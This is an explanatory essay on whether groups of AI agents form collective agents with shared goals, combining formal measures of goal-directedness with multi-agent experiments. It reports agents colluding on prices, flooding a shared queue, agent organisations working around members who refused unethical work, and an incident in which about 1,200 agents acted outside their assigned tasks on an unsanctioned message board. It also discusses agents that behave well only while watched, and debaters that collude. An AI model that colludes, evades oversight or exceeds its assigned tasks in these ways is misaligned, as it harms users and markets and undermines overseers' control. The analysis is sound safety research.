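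In the main example in "Discovering Agents", a mouse stands on ice with one square to its left and one to its right. It reaches the square it heads for three times out of four and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so heading right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time. If experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, heading left becomes the better way to get the cheese, and a mouse that has had time to learn this should switch. Switching suggests that the mouse cares about where it ends up, or about something that depends on where it ends up. To find out which, the experimenters could give the mouse cheese regardless of its position. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

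By this definition, a finished thermostat is not an agent on its own. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, most AI models trained by trial and error count as agents only together with their training process, because they keep their old strategy until someone retrains them. A group of AI agents might also be an agent only in combination with an operator who keeps adjusting it.

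MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. The score measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. If the system has n options, and u(d) is the expected utility of option d, the goal predicts that the system will choose d with a probability π_β(d) proportional to exp(β × u(d)). The number β measures how reliably the system pursues the goal, and the score uses whichever β predicts best:

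score = max over β of E[log π_β(d) − log(1/n)]

A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, because the average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese and a mouse that always avoids it both score 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts both mice's behaviour equally well.

A constant utility function scores zero, because a goal that makes all options equally good predicts random behaviour whatever β is. MacDermott and colleagues prove that any goal the system cannot affect also scores zero. In a simulated maze, the score for the intended goal fell as they made that goal easier to reach, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

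Utility functions written after the fact remain a problem, because any system that does not act randomly gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Measuring goals only over variables other than the system's own behavior, such as where the mouse ends up, avoids this, but somebody has to choose the variables. The score can also mislead if the system later faces different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might help to separate real goals from ones that only happen to fit the system's behavior.

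### A pair that maximises what neither member does

Jørgensen and colleagues extend these ideas to groups. Their models distinguish events from the rules that produce them. For a delivery company, a van's late arrival today is an event, and the chance of being late on each road is a rule. Let S be a decision, s the rule for making it, and c the rules for everything else. The decision-maker is an agent with the utility function U if, whatever c is, its rule is one of those with the highest expected utility:

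s ∈ argmax over s′ of E[U | s′, c]

It is a *non-trivial agent* if there are also two sets of circumstances, c and c′, in which it would respond differently to the same observations:

P_c(S | observations) ≠ P_c′(S | observations)

A brick is not a non-trivial agent, because it does the same thing whatever happens elsewhere. But a printer that jams more often after the office changes its paper supplier still meets the definition, even with a constant utility function, since any behaviour maximises that. A testable claim must also name a utility function by which some responses would be worse than others.

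The other ingredient is *causal abstraction*, which makes precise when a simple model can stand in for a detailed one. Suppose a detailed model describes every member of a group, using variables V, and a simple model describes the group as one decision-maker, using variables V*. We need a translation τ from detailed outcomes to simple ones, and a translation ω from interventions in the detailed model to interventions in the simple one. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

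P_detailed(τ(V) | do(y)) = P_simple(V* | do(ω(y)))

Suppose we change something in the detailed model and summarise the result. We should get the same answer if we instead translate the change into the simple model and work out its effect there. The group counts as a collective agent if a simple model meets this condition and its single decision-maker is an agent.

For example, suppose a machine learning system has a critic that predicts how likely a customer is to tip if a van takes each of two roads, and an actor that picks the road with the higher prediction. The van has a 90 percent chance of arriving on time by the main road and a 20 percent chance by the back road. Customers tip 80 percent of the time if the van is on time and 10 percent if it is late. An accurate critic therefore predicts a tip with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 for the main road and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1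 = 0.24 for the back road, so the actor takes the main road.

Neither the actor nor the critic is maximising tips. If roadworks slow the main road but we hold the critic's predictions fixed, the actor keeps taking the main road, because it responds only to the predictions. The critic does respond to roadworks, but only to stay accurate, and it does just as well by correctly predicting no tip as by correctly predicting a tip. But when both can adjust, the van always takes the road with the better chance of a tip. If the main road becomes so slow that only 10 percent of vans are on time, the critic's prediction for it falls to 0.17 and the actor switches to the back road.

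A model with one agent that maximises tips makes the same predictions without including the critic. Kenton and colleagues suggested such a model, and Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that it is a valid abstraction. The single-agent model matters for safety because a standard incentive analysis suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has a reason to influence whether the van is on time, although the system as a whole clearly does.

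The proof covers changes to the roads and to customers' habits, but not tampering with the critic. If a hacker made the critic overrate the back road, the van would take it and collect fewer tips, and the single-agent model would not predict this. So "the pair maximises tips" is a claim about how the pair responds to a particular range of changes.

A group whose members share a goal can still fail the test. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents with the same utility function each choose between two options. Suppose the options are an old and a new file format. Both agents get 0 if their formats differ, 1 if both use the old format and 2 if both use the new one. If each agent makes the best choice given the other's current format, they may stay with the old format forever, because switching alone would make things worse. The single-agent model would predict this incorrectly,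 since one agent in charge of both files would always pick the new format. If each agent instead assumed that the other would follow its choice, both would pick the new format and the pair would be a collective agent. Whether a group is one agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about each other as well as on what they want.

These definitions apply to groups that have reached an equilibrium. Agents that are still learning may cycle through strategies, and the models do not describe this.

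### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, Proposition 16, that can show that a group is *not* a non-trivial agent. It applies to *strong* abstractions, in which every intervention in the simple model corresponds to at least one in the detailed model. It has two further conditions:

- The members whose behaviour makes up the group's decision all follow fixed rules, which do not change when the rules elsewhere change.
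- The simple model's description of what the group observes never merges situations that the detailed model keeps apart.

This works because any two sets of circumstances in the simple model each correspond to some circumstances in the detailed model, and the members follow the same rules in both. They therefore respond to any given observation in the same way, and so does the group.

Without the second condition, fixed rules could look flexible. Suppose some email-sorting agents always forward invoices and delete advertisements, but the simple model records both only as "email". If more advertisements arrive, the group will forward a smaller share of its email and will seem to have changed its policy.

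Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could help with *debate*, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate could fail if the debaters colluded, so it would be useful to prove that they do not form a collective agent. But Proposition 16 may give less assurance than it seems to. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, yet it can read that a plan has failed and try another. If the detailed model treats everything an agent reads as an observation, the agent's rule never changes. The proposition could then rule out a collective agent even if a group of such agents pursued an outcome very flexibly.

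### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Real groups will seldom match a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close one comes. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens live in five countries, and each country votes on how much to pollute. If country c pollutes q_c, and all the countries together pollute Q, then citizen i of country c gets the utility

a_i q_c − b_i q_c² − d_i Q²

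The first two terms are the net benefit of the country's own pollution, and the last is the harm from everyone's. An intervention lowers a_i for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. In the detailed model, all the citizens are players, and the outcome is an equilibrium of their voting. The simple model has only five agents, the countries, each with a utility function of the same form:

A_c q_c − B_c q_c² − D_c Q²

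A country maximises this when q_c = A_c/(2B_c) − (D_c/B_c)Q. A neural network learns from 1,000 examples to convert changes in citizens' preferences into a value of A_c/B_c for each country. The test uses 500 new interventions and compares the model with a baseline that always predicts the pre-intervention pollution levels.

| Voting rule | How a country decides | Model's error | Baseline's error |
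|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | It picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens, and payments give them a reason to report their preferences honestly | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | It takes the median of its citizens' votes | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The errors are average absolute errors, added up over the five countries. For comparison, total pollution is about 8 when all citizens have average preferences.

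The model was bound to do well under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the same form as the country's utility function. The remaining error comes from the learning. Good performance was not guaranteed under median voting, so the low error there is more informative. Under a random dictator, each draw gives a country definite preferences, but the next draw may give it different ones, so no single utility function predicts its choices well. Part of the error is unavoidable noise, as the baseline's large error also suggests.

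Even the result for median voting is weaker evidence of collective agency than it looks. Once the ratios D_c/B_c are fixed, setting each A_c/B_c to 2(q_c + (D_c/B_c)Q) makes any given set of pollution levels the one the five countries would choose. The network calculates each country's A_c/B_c from changes to all 1,000 citizens, including those in other countries. A flexible enough network could therefore fit any rule whose results depend predictably on citizens' preferences, even if one country copied its neighbour. A stricter test would make each country's utility function depend only on its own citizens and require the model to predict how the country responds when only foreigners' preferences change.

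The simulation also assumes that interventions do not change D_c/B_c, which is true for Vickrey–Clarke–Groves but may be false for other rules. And it includes only interventions that make pollution somewhat less attractive. A country that behaves like one agent after a small tax might not do so during a trade war. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept.

### Whether a goal depends on the observer

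Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such measures show how well a model fits a system and cannot reveal an objective property of it. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we could keep refining these descriptions indefinitely. The measures also fail when the goal makes no difference to behavior. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese behaves just like one wandering at random.

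Testing for goals by prediction is harder in groups, because each agent's best move depends on the others' strategies. Suppose two mice are competing for cheese and one walks away from it. The other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The amount of calculation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this could be a limitation of the classifiers, but they suspect that networks can pursue the same goal in too many different ways for anyone to identify it from the weights.

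These objections are reasons to doubt that one score could settle what a system wants, but experiments can answer many of the questions about the mouse. We could feed it first, or offer it another kind of cheese. A maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese, so we could add some. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in practice if people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of many agents.

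Abel and colleagues argue more generally that whether something is an agent depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices about where it begins and ends, which variables to consider when asking what caused its actions, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, the list of failed tests that a group of AI agents shares can count as part of the group or part of its surroundings.

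Abel and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary, but the resulting claims need not be arbitrary. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both speeds are facts even though we choose which one to ask about.

Some frames also predict better than others, and Abel and colleagues mention this as a possible way to choose between them. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would not need to think about beliefs and desires, but Dennett thought they would miss a real pattern in human behaviour if they didn't. Similarly, whether a single-agent model predicts how a group will respond to an intervention is a fact about the group, even if some observers have no use for the model.

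Two frames can give different answers without conflicting. One model of the delivery system contains two agents and the other contains one, but both correctly predict which road the van will take during roadworks. Someone worried about hackers should use the model that includes the critic. Frames conflict if they predict different results for the same intervention, and we can then test them by carrying it out. For example, a rise in one firm's costs shows whether two firms are competing or acting as one. People should choose the boundary, the variables and the utility function before they see the results, so that they can't adjust the frame until it fits. A constant utility function predicts nothing in any frame, so this precaution isn't needed to rule it out.

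A more serious problem is that a frame that predicts well now may fail in new situations. Suppose an operator has changed a group of AI agents in a hundred ways, and each time the group responded as a single agent trying to write correct code would. If a human reviewer read the code every time, an agent trying only to satisfy the reviewer might have responded identically. The two goals would lead to different behaviour once the reviewer is gone, so the operator should also test the group without a reviewer, in a safe setting, before leaving it to work unsupervised.

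## What experiments and incidents with groups of AI agents show

When a group of AI agents produces a joint result, a shared goal is only one possible explanation. The agents may be so similar that they all react in the same way, as identical thermostats in neighboring houses all turn on the heating on a cold night. Or the result may come from each agent acting for its own benefit, as when shoppers join the shortest queue.

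These explanations can be combined, but they predict different responses to interventions. If similarity explains a result, replacing some of the members with a different model should change the result. If individual incentives explain it, changing the members' rewards should change it. If the group has a shared goal, its members should compensate for disturbances even when they gain nothing individually from doing so.

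### Thirty agents and one name

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of the company's Claude models. In one, 30 agents running on the same model started building a computer game at the same time. Each could create a *branch*, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 of the 30 gave their branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

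Similarity between the agents is a much better explanation for why they chose the same name than their shared goal of building a game. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance", meaning that they often act alike where people would do many different things. Agents who were coordinating would have avoided duplicates, because separate pieces of work need separate names, and no agent gained anything by choosing the same name as the others.

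One could check this by starting agents one at a time, with no contact between them. If a lone agent picks this name about 60 percent of the time, then 30 agents will produce about 18 branches with that name without influencing each other. The same baseline would help test other claims about coordination, since isolated copies of a model can also look coordinated.

### The flooded queue

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, and soon set up programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

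It is hard to think of a shared goal this would serve. If the system had room for only 117 jobs, the agents could have filled it with 117 requests, but each agent had a reason to ask more often than the others. This is a *social dilemma*, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group does badly. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that AI assistants acting rationally for their users can produce poor collective outcomes in such situations.

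Anthropic presents the flood as a danger of similarity, because agents that all make the same choice can suddenly exhaust a resource. To test whether the flood came from a shared habit or from incentives, an operator could pick jobs at random and count only one request per agent, so that repeating a request would gain nothing. If the same agents stopped repeating requests, incentives would explain the flood. If they continued, it would look more like a shared habit. Mixing different models under the original rules probably wouldn't help for long, since a few agents that made frequent requests would give all the others a reason to ask more often.

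### High prices with and without an agreement

Anthropic also set up markets with three to eight agents as sellers, all with the same costs and each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the experimenters removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list.

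Anthropic counts this as collusion too. The sign of collusion is a price that stays above the competitive level. Equal prices alone wouldn't show it, because identical sellers who compete hard also charge the same price.

Sellers can have selfish reasons to keep prices high even without an agreement. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied a market in which four sellers each earn about 0.20 per round if they all charge the price that maximises their joint profit, and about 0.08 if they compete. If one of them cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at the joint-profit price of 2.05, it earns 0.34 in that round. Suppose the others would respond by competing for ever, and that a seller values profit in each round at δ times profit in the round before. The cut doesn't pay if

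0.20/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08δ/(1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least about 0.54. A sufficiently patient seller will therefore keep its price high for its own sake.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether patience has this effect on AI agents. They told agents running on the language model DeepSeek-R1 to maximise profit over a long or a short period.

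| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The two impatient agents were as similar to each other as the two patient ones but didn't collude, so similarity alone isn't enough to produce collusion. A larger and a smaller model colluded almost as much as identical models did. Both results favour incentives over similarity as the explanation for collusion.

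Incentives alone don't explain how the sellers behaved in Lee's experiment. Lee gave the cheapest models from four companies the same instructions and no way to communicate, and ran each of 11 combinations 20 times for 200 rounds. In markets with four sellers using the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, Gemini sellers 72 percent, and DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above the level that would have maximised their joint profit. All these sellers faced the same incentives, so the differences must come from the models.

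Mixing the models did not generally reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the unmixed markets, and markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average unmixed market. Which models were present mattered more than whether they were all the same.

The mixed markets don't look much like a cartel with a shared goal. Gemini kept prices high while its partners charged a few cents less and earned more. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five. That low rate is also hard to reconcile with the calculation above, in which the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. Individual incentives make collusion possible, but how much occurs seems to depend on how particular models tend to behave.

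The sellers who agreed on minimum prices in Anthropic's experiment are better candidates for having a shared goal. Raising one seller's costs, as in the test for a cartel, would show whether they were pursuing their joint profit or only avoiding a price war.

### Three copies with conflicting instructions

Copies of a model don't necessarily work together. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each of several models, and each trial lasted up to four hours.

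With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the trials ended in a truce, meaning that all three agents agreed on a way to settle the conflict. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials ended by force or didn't end at all. Some trials ended in passivity, meaning that all but one agent gave up. In a few trials with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one side won by force, but the agents later agreed to a truce instead.

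The conflicting instructions explain why the agents clashed, but how the clash ended seems to depend heavily on the model. A truce may also give the three agents a shared aim that none had at the start. One could test this by restarting one agent with its original instructions and letting it read the record of the truce. If it complied, or the others held it to the agreement, the truce would be guiding the group. If the conflict resumed, the truce was probably just three separate decisions to stop.

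### Conventions that nobody aimed for

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents had the results of their last five games, but no information that they belonged to a group.

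With all four models tested, the groups of agents settled on a single letter. With three of the models, they did so within 15 rounds (a round is as many games as there are agents). Even groups of 200 agents reached agreement.

Individual incentives explain this well. The more agents use a letter, the more likely an agent is to match its partner by choosing it, so agreement is an equilibrium, much like equal queues. One could test whether the group also aims at agreement by dividing it into two halves that rarely meet. Agents that only want to match their partners would accept a different letter in each half, but a group that aimed at general agreement would try to get both halves to use the same letter.

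All the letters earned agents the same reward, so incentives don't explain why groups settled on some much more often than others. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only between Q and M, they picked M 50.8 percent of the time in their first game, which is consistent with having no preference. By the third game, they picked M 56.3 percent of the time, and groups usually settled on it.

Part of the reason is how the agents responded to mixed results. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. When the letters in this history were swapped, agents chose Q only 45 percent of the time, whereas unbiased agents would have chosen it 85 percent of the time.

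Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can have a bias even when its members, tested in isolation, have none. This is true if we test the members before their first game, when their memories are empty. But the preference for M was already present in how a single agent responds to certain histories, which that test leaves out.

A follow-up study supports this reading. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how a single agent responds to every possible history and used these records to simulate groups. The results closely matched those of live groups. The simulations also showed that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse a preference. For the words "her" and "his", single agents had almost the same leanings in all four models, but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his"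 with the other two. In sufficiently large groups that reached agreement, the same word won every time for a given model.

Similarity therefore explains which convention wins, at least in groups of copies of one model. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that one can predict what a population will do by measuring how a single agent responds to its surroundings. It adds that the prediction must account for who is connected to whom when agents see only what their own contacts do.

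### When a group returns to its opinion

An established convention can be hard to change. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. They found that these agents had to make up between 2 and 67 percent of the group to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter. A group that strongly resists such a change may seem to have the goal of keeping its convention.

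*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* shows how such resistance can arise without a goal. In its experiments, 50 copies of a model repeatedly chose between two opinions, A and B, after seeing how many of the others held each. None of them remembered earlier rounds. The probability that an agent chose A closely followed

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where m runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning toward A.

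For example, with β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 69 percent of the time. But if about 94 percent of a large group already supports B, the formula predicts that support for B will stay at that level. Most agents would then support an opinion they lean against, because each sees a large majority for it.

The experimenters also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On one question, 35 stubborn agents switched the group to the other opinion, and the group kept that opinion after they were removed. On another, the group returned to favouring renewable energy even after the experimenters had added and removed 225 stubborn opponents.

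On Nagel's account, the return to renewable energy is evidence of a goal. But the agents' own leaning was strong enough to bring each of them back separately, and nothing in the group represented the opinion as something to restore. An experiment could test for a shared goal by giving agents the chance to remove or persuade the stubborn opponents. Agents that only follow their leaning and the majority would have no reason to do either.

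### Measuring coordination beyond the sum of the members

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes a task in which agents had to become different from one another to succeed, unlike the naming game, where groups succeed by becoming alike. Each agent in a group of ten GPT-4.1 agents proposed a whole number, and the group tried to make the proposals add up to a hidden number. The agents didn't know the group's size or what the others had proposed. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

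Suppose the hidden number is 55. If everyone proposes 5, the total is too low, and if everyone then proposes 6, it is too high. Agents who all respond alike will go back and forth forever. The group can succeed only if some agents change their proposals while others keep theirs.

Riedl looks for *synergy*, information that the members of a group carry jointly but not individually. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Knowing the position of one switch tells us nothing about the lamp, but knowing both tells us everything. In Riedl's game, let Vₜ be the group's error in round t and Xₖ,ₜ the proposal of agent k. One of the measures is

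S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. S is positive when the group's current error gives more information about its next error than we get by adding up the information from each proposal.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the rules of the game. In the second, they also had a persona, such as an occupation and personality traits. In the third, they had the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

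Groups showed statistical signs of synergy under all three conditions. Only about 3.5 percent of the groups had a significant result individually, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance, but the combined result was highly significant. The effect is therefore probably small but common.

Only the groups with the extra instruction had both stable differences between members and behaviour closely tied to the group's progress, but they weren't significantly more likely to succeed than the others. Groups with more synergy and more alignment among their members did better, but neither predicted success on its own.

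*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends such tests for anyone who claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. They help check vague claims about teamwork, but they don't test for goals. The groups that had only the rules showed synergy even though their behaviour remained largely uncoordinated. Riedl also notes that synergy can arise in very simple systems.

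In this game, the instructions gave every agent the same goal, and similarity among the agents made it harder to reach. It is uncertain whether they pursued the goal as a group. Riedl shuffled the records of the game to see which patterns depended on particular agents. An experimenter could go further and fix one agent's proposal far too high during a game. The others would presumably lower theirs, but each might do this only because it had been told that the total was too high. The experimenter would have to compare the group with isolated agents that received the same feedback, to see whether the group divided up the correction better.

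### An organisation with an assigned goal

Most companies that deploy groups of AI agents will presumably give them a common task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations made up of copies of the same model. In ten scenarios, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client whose business goal conflicted with ethical guidelines. In two others, a team writing software faced a similar conflict.

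With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters who didn't know which had written each proposal gave the organisations an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents. Similarity between the members can't explain this difference, because the single agents used the same model.

The organisations clearly had an assigned goal, and some pursued it somewhat persistently. When some agents refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and finished it without them. The organisation thus reached the same outcome by another route, which counts towards having a goal on Nagel's account.

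But the division of labour may explain much of the difference in ethics. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, often didn't consider ethics at all, while agents with a broader view of the task raised concerns. One could test this by giving every agent the whole brief and the ethical guidelines, without changing the business goal. If the organisation then behaved as ethically as a single agent, the earlier difference came from what its agents had overlooked. If it still worked around objections that all its agents had seen, the shared business goal would be a better explanation.

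The results also varied by model and task. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consultancy scenarios shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05, but in a task about recommending news it stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the GPT models. Changing the structure of the consultancies made little difference to the gap. But in experiments with agents that act in physical settings, *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) found that the same model and workers could produce different collective outcomes under different principles of organisation. So we can't predict what an organisation will do from its members' model alone.

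### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board that Grinbaum studied. They acted outside the tasks OpenAI had given them. Nobody had told them to form a group, so this case could reveal a collective goal no operator had assigned.

Grinbaum draws on an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to describe the social order that the agents developed. The agents worked out how to identify themselves, address messages and claim shared resources. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to pause or block each other's actions. New agents adopted these conventions after seeing others use them.

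Some agents became coordinators. One agent that had helped start the board passed a file of its accumulated work to another, which then assigned tasks to many others. Those agents often delegated parts of their work. When a coordinator disappeared, its projects could continue because later agents could read the record and take over.

Some agents also risked ending their own runs to produce information that the rest of the group could use. One agent promised to do this, writing "We should obey collective", but then asked for a delay. When another agent reminded it of its commitment, it wrote that it would keep its promise.

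Grinbaum argues that a higher-level entity, "the Board", emerged from these interactions. Nobody created it on purpose, but it outlasted individual members, contained different roles, and had rules that agents treated as reasons to act. Grinbaum calls this *self-transcendence*, meaning that the agents produced an order that then constrained them as if it came from outside.

This seems a fair description, but it doesn't follow that the Board had a goal. Grinbaum compares the Board's autonomy to that of queues and markets, which also constrain the people who create them. A supermarket queue can make a shopper wait without having a goal.

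Grinbaum concedes that the Board had no unified procedure for making decisions. If two coordinators had different goals, then nothing determined what the Board's goal was. Some of the individual projects are better candidates for having goals, because when an agent takes over a project from the record, the objective can outlast the agent that first pursued it. But even the most prominent coordinator did not direct everything the agents did together.

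### Similar agents with a common interest

The main rival explanation is that the agents were similar and wanted similar things. Simon (2026) reports in *The Crowd in the Machine* that agents independently invented the same system of mailboxes without having seen anyone use it. Simon notes that a shared disposition could explain this, but so could similar instructions, training or surroundings. The case resembles that of the 18 agents that chose the same branch name. Grinbaum likewise thinks the agents had learned words such as "veto" and "commitment" from human writing during training, though they had to organise themselves to use them.

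The agents also had their own reasons to seek contact. Some had impossible tasks, and *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) finds that agents unable to finish a task ask for help on a channel nobody assigned them. In another reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted others much more often after the researchers added one sentence about the agents having been trained to collaborate. Individual need and a general willingness to cooperate could therefore have started the exchange without any shared goal.

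The agents that made sacrifices for others are harder to explain in this way, since an agent gains nothing from information that arrives after its run has ended. But recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, so the volunteers had less to lose. A model that has learned to be helpful might also help anyone who asks. The agent that asked for a delay later wrote, after a reminder, that it would honour its commitment. This is better evidence that the group's rules made a difference, though such written reasoning may not be reliable.

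Some agents refused to join in or challenged their peers, and at least one used the veto convention to stop another agent's plan. These objections rarely changed the group's overall course. Simon thinks it is more accurate to describe the collective as a range of responses than as a single actor. The investigators warned that their analysis relied on automated tools and might overstate how well the agents coordinated.

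Many agents and a place to write are not enough to produce this kind of order. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about 185,000 active agents wrote more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds many of the statistical patterns of human online communities there, but *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds no robust evidence that the agents adapted to the society around them. The agents on OpenAI's board had more reason to depend on each other, which may explain the difference, but the two cases differ in many other ways.

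Similarity and common interests probably explain how the agents found each other and why they developed such similar conventions. They don't fully explain why agents continued to follow commitments and projects that others had started. Their doing so is evidence that parts of the collective shared goals, but not that the whole Board had a single goal.

Jørgensen and colleagues propose their causal test for groups that interact through shared memory or a shared environment, which would include this group. In a safe simulation, researchers could replace some of the agents with different models to measure the effect of the agents' similarity. They could also give every agent the help it needed to finish its own task, while leaving the board and its projects in place. If the agents then left, they had probably been a crowd with a common interest. If they stayed, replaced lost coordinators and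 recruited newcomers to a project that none of them needed, a shared goal would be the better explanation.

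## What to align when the system is more than one model

OpenAI would presumably have wanted to prevent what the agents on its message board did together, whether or not they shared a goal. Yet most alignment research considers one AI system at a time, often serving one person. Grinbaum concludes from the incident that this has to change, but leaves the engineering problem of aligning groups to others.

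An *alignment target* is whatever people try to bring into line with human values, in its goals or behaviour, such as a model, a group of agents or an institution. The argument for targets larger than a single model assumes that collectives have lasting tendencies and that their members' goals do not determine those tendencies. If both assumptions are true, a collective could be misaligned even if every member were aligned.

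### Five hospitals and one supplier

Suppose five hospitals each have an AI agent that buys surgical gloves from the same supplier. Each hospital uses 200 boxes a week, and the supplier can make 1,200 a week. Each agent follows a sensible rule of keeping enough gloves on order to cover the delivery time, so it orders 200 extra boxes for every extra week of delay.

One day a breakdown adds a week to delivery times. The agents respond by ordering 1,000 extra boxes between them. Those boxes take the supplier another five sixths of a week to make, so the delay grows and the agents order more. If they react much faster than the supplier can catch up, the delay approaches

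1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + … = 6 weeks

Every agent did what its hospital asked, and nothing in the system aimed for a six-week delay, but the hospitals still have to postpone operations. A collective can therefore be misaligned without having any goal.

### Testing the premises

The example assumes that the agents keep reacting in the same way. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gives a more benign example of a lasting tendency, a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process* because the result does not depend much on which agents do which steps.

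In Critch's main example, companies hand over management to AI because they would fall behind if they didn't. The automated companies then trade more and more with each other, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Critch gives two versions, which differ in whether AI replaces managers or engineers first, but both end the same way.

Stories like this show only how a tendency could last. A reviewer who admires the post doubts its assumption that companies always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to automation. The experiments with AI agents are firmer evidence, since some groups kept an opinion after the experimenters removed the stubborn agents that had imposed it. The first premise is true of those groups, but it needs separate evidence for each collective.

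The second premise has better support. If the glove supplier could make 2,000 boxes a week instead of 1,200, a one-week delay would grow to two weeks instead of six, even with the same agents and goals. We therefore cannot predict the length of the delay from the agents' goals alone.

Agents that share a goal can still fail as a group. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make decisions such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right.

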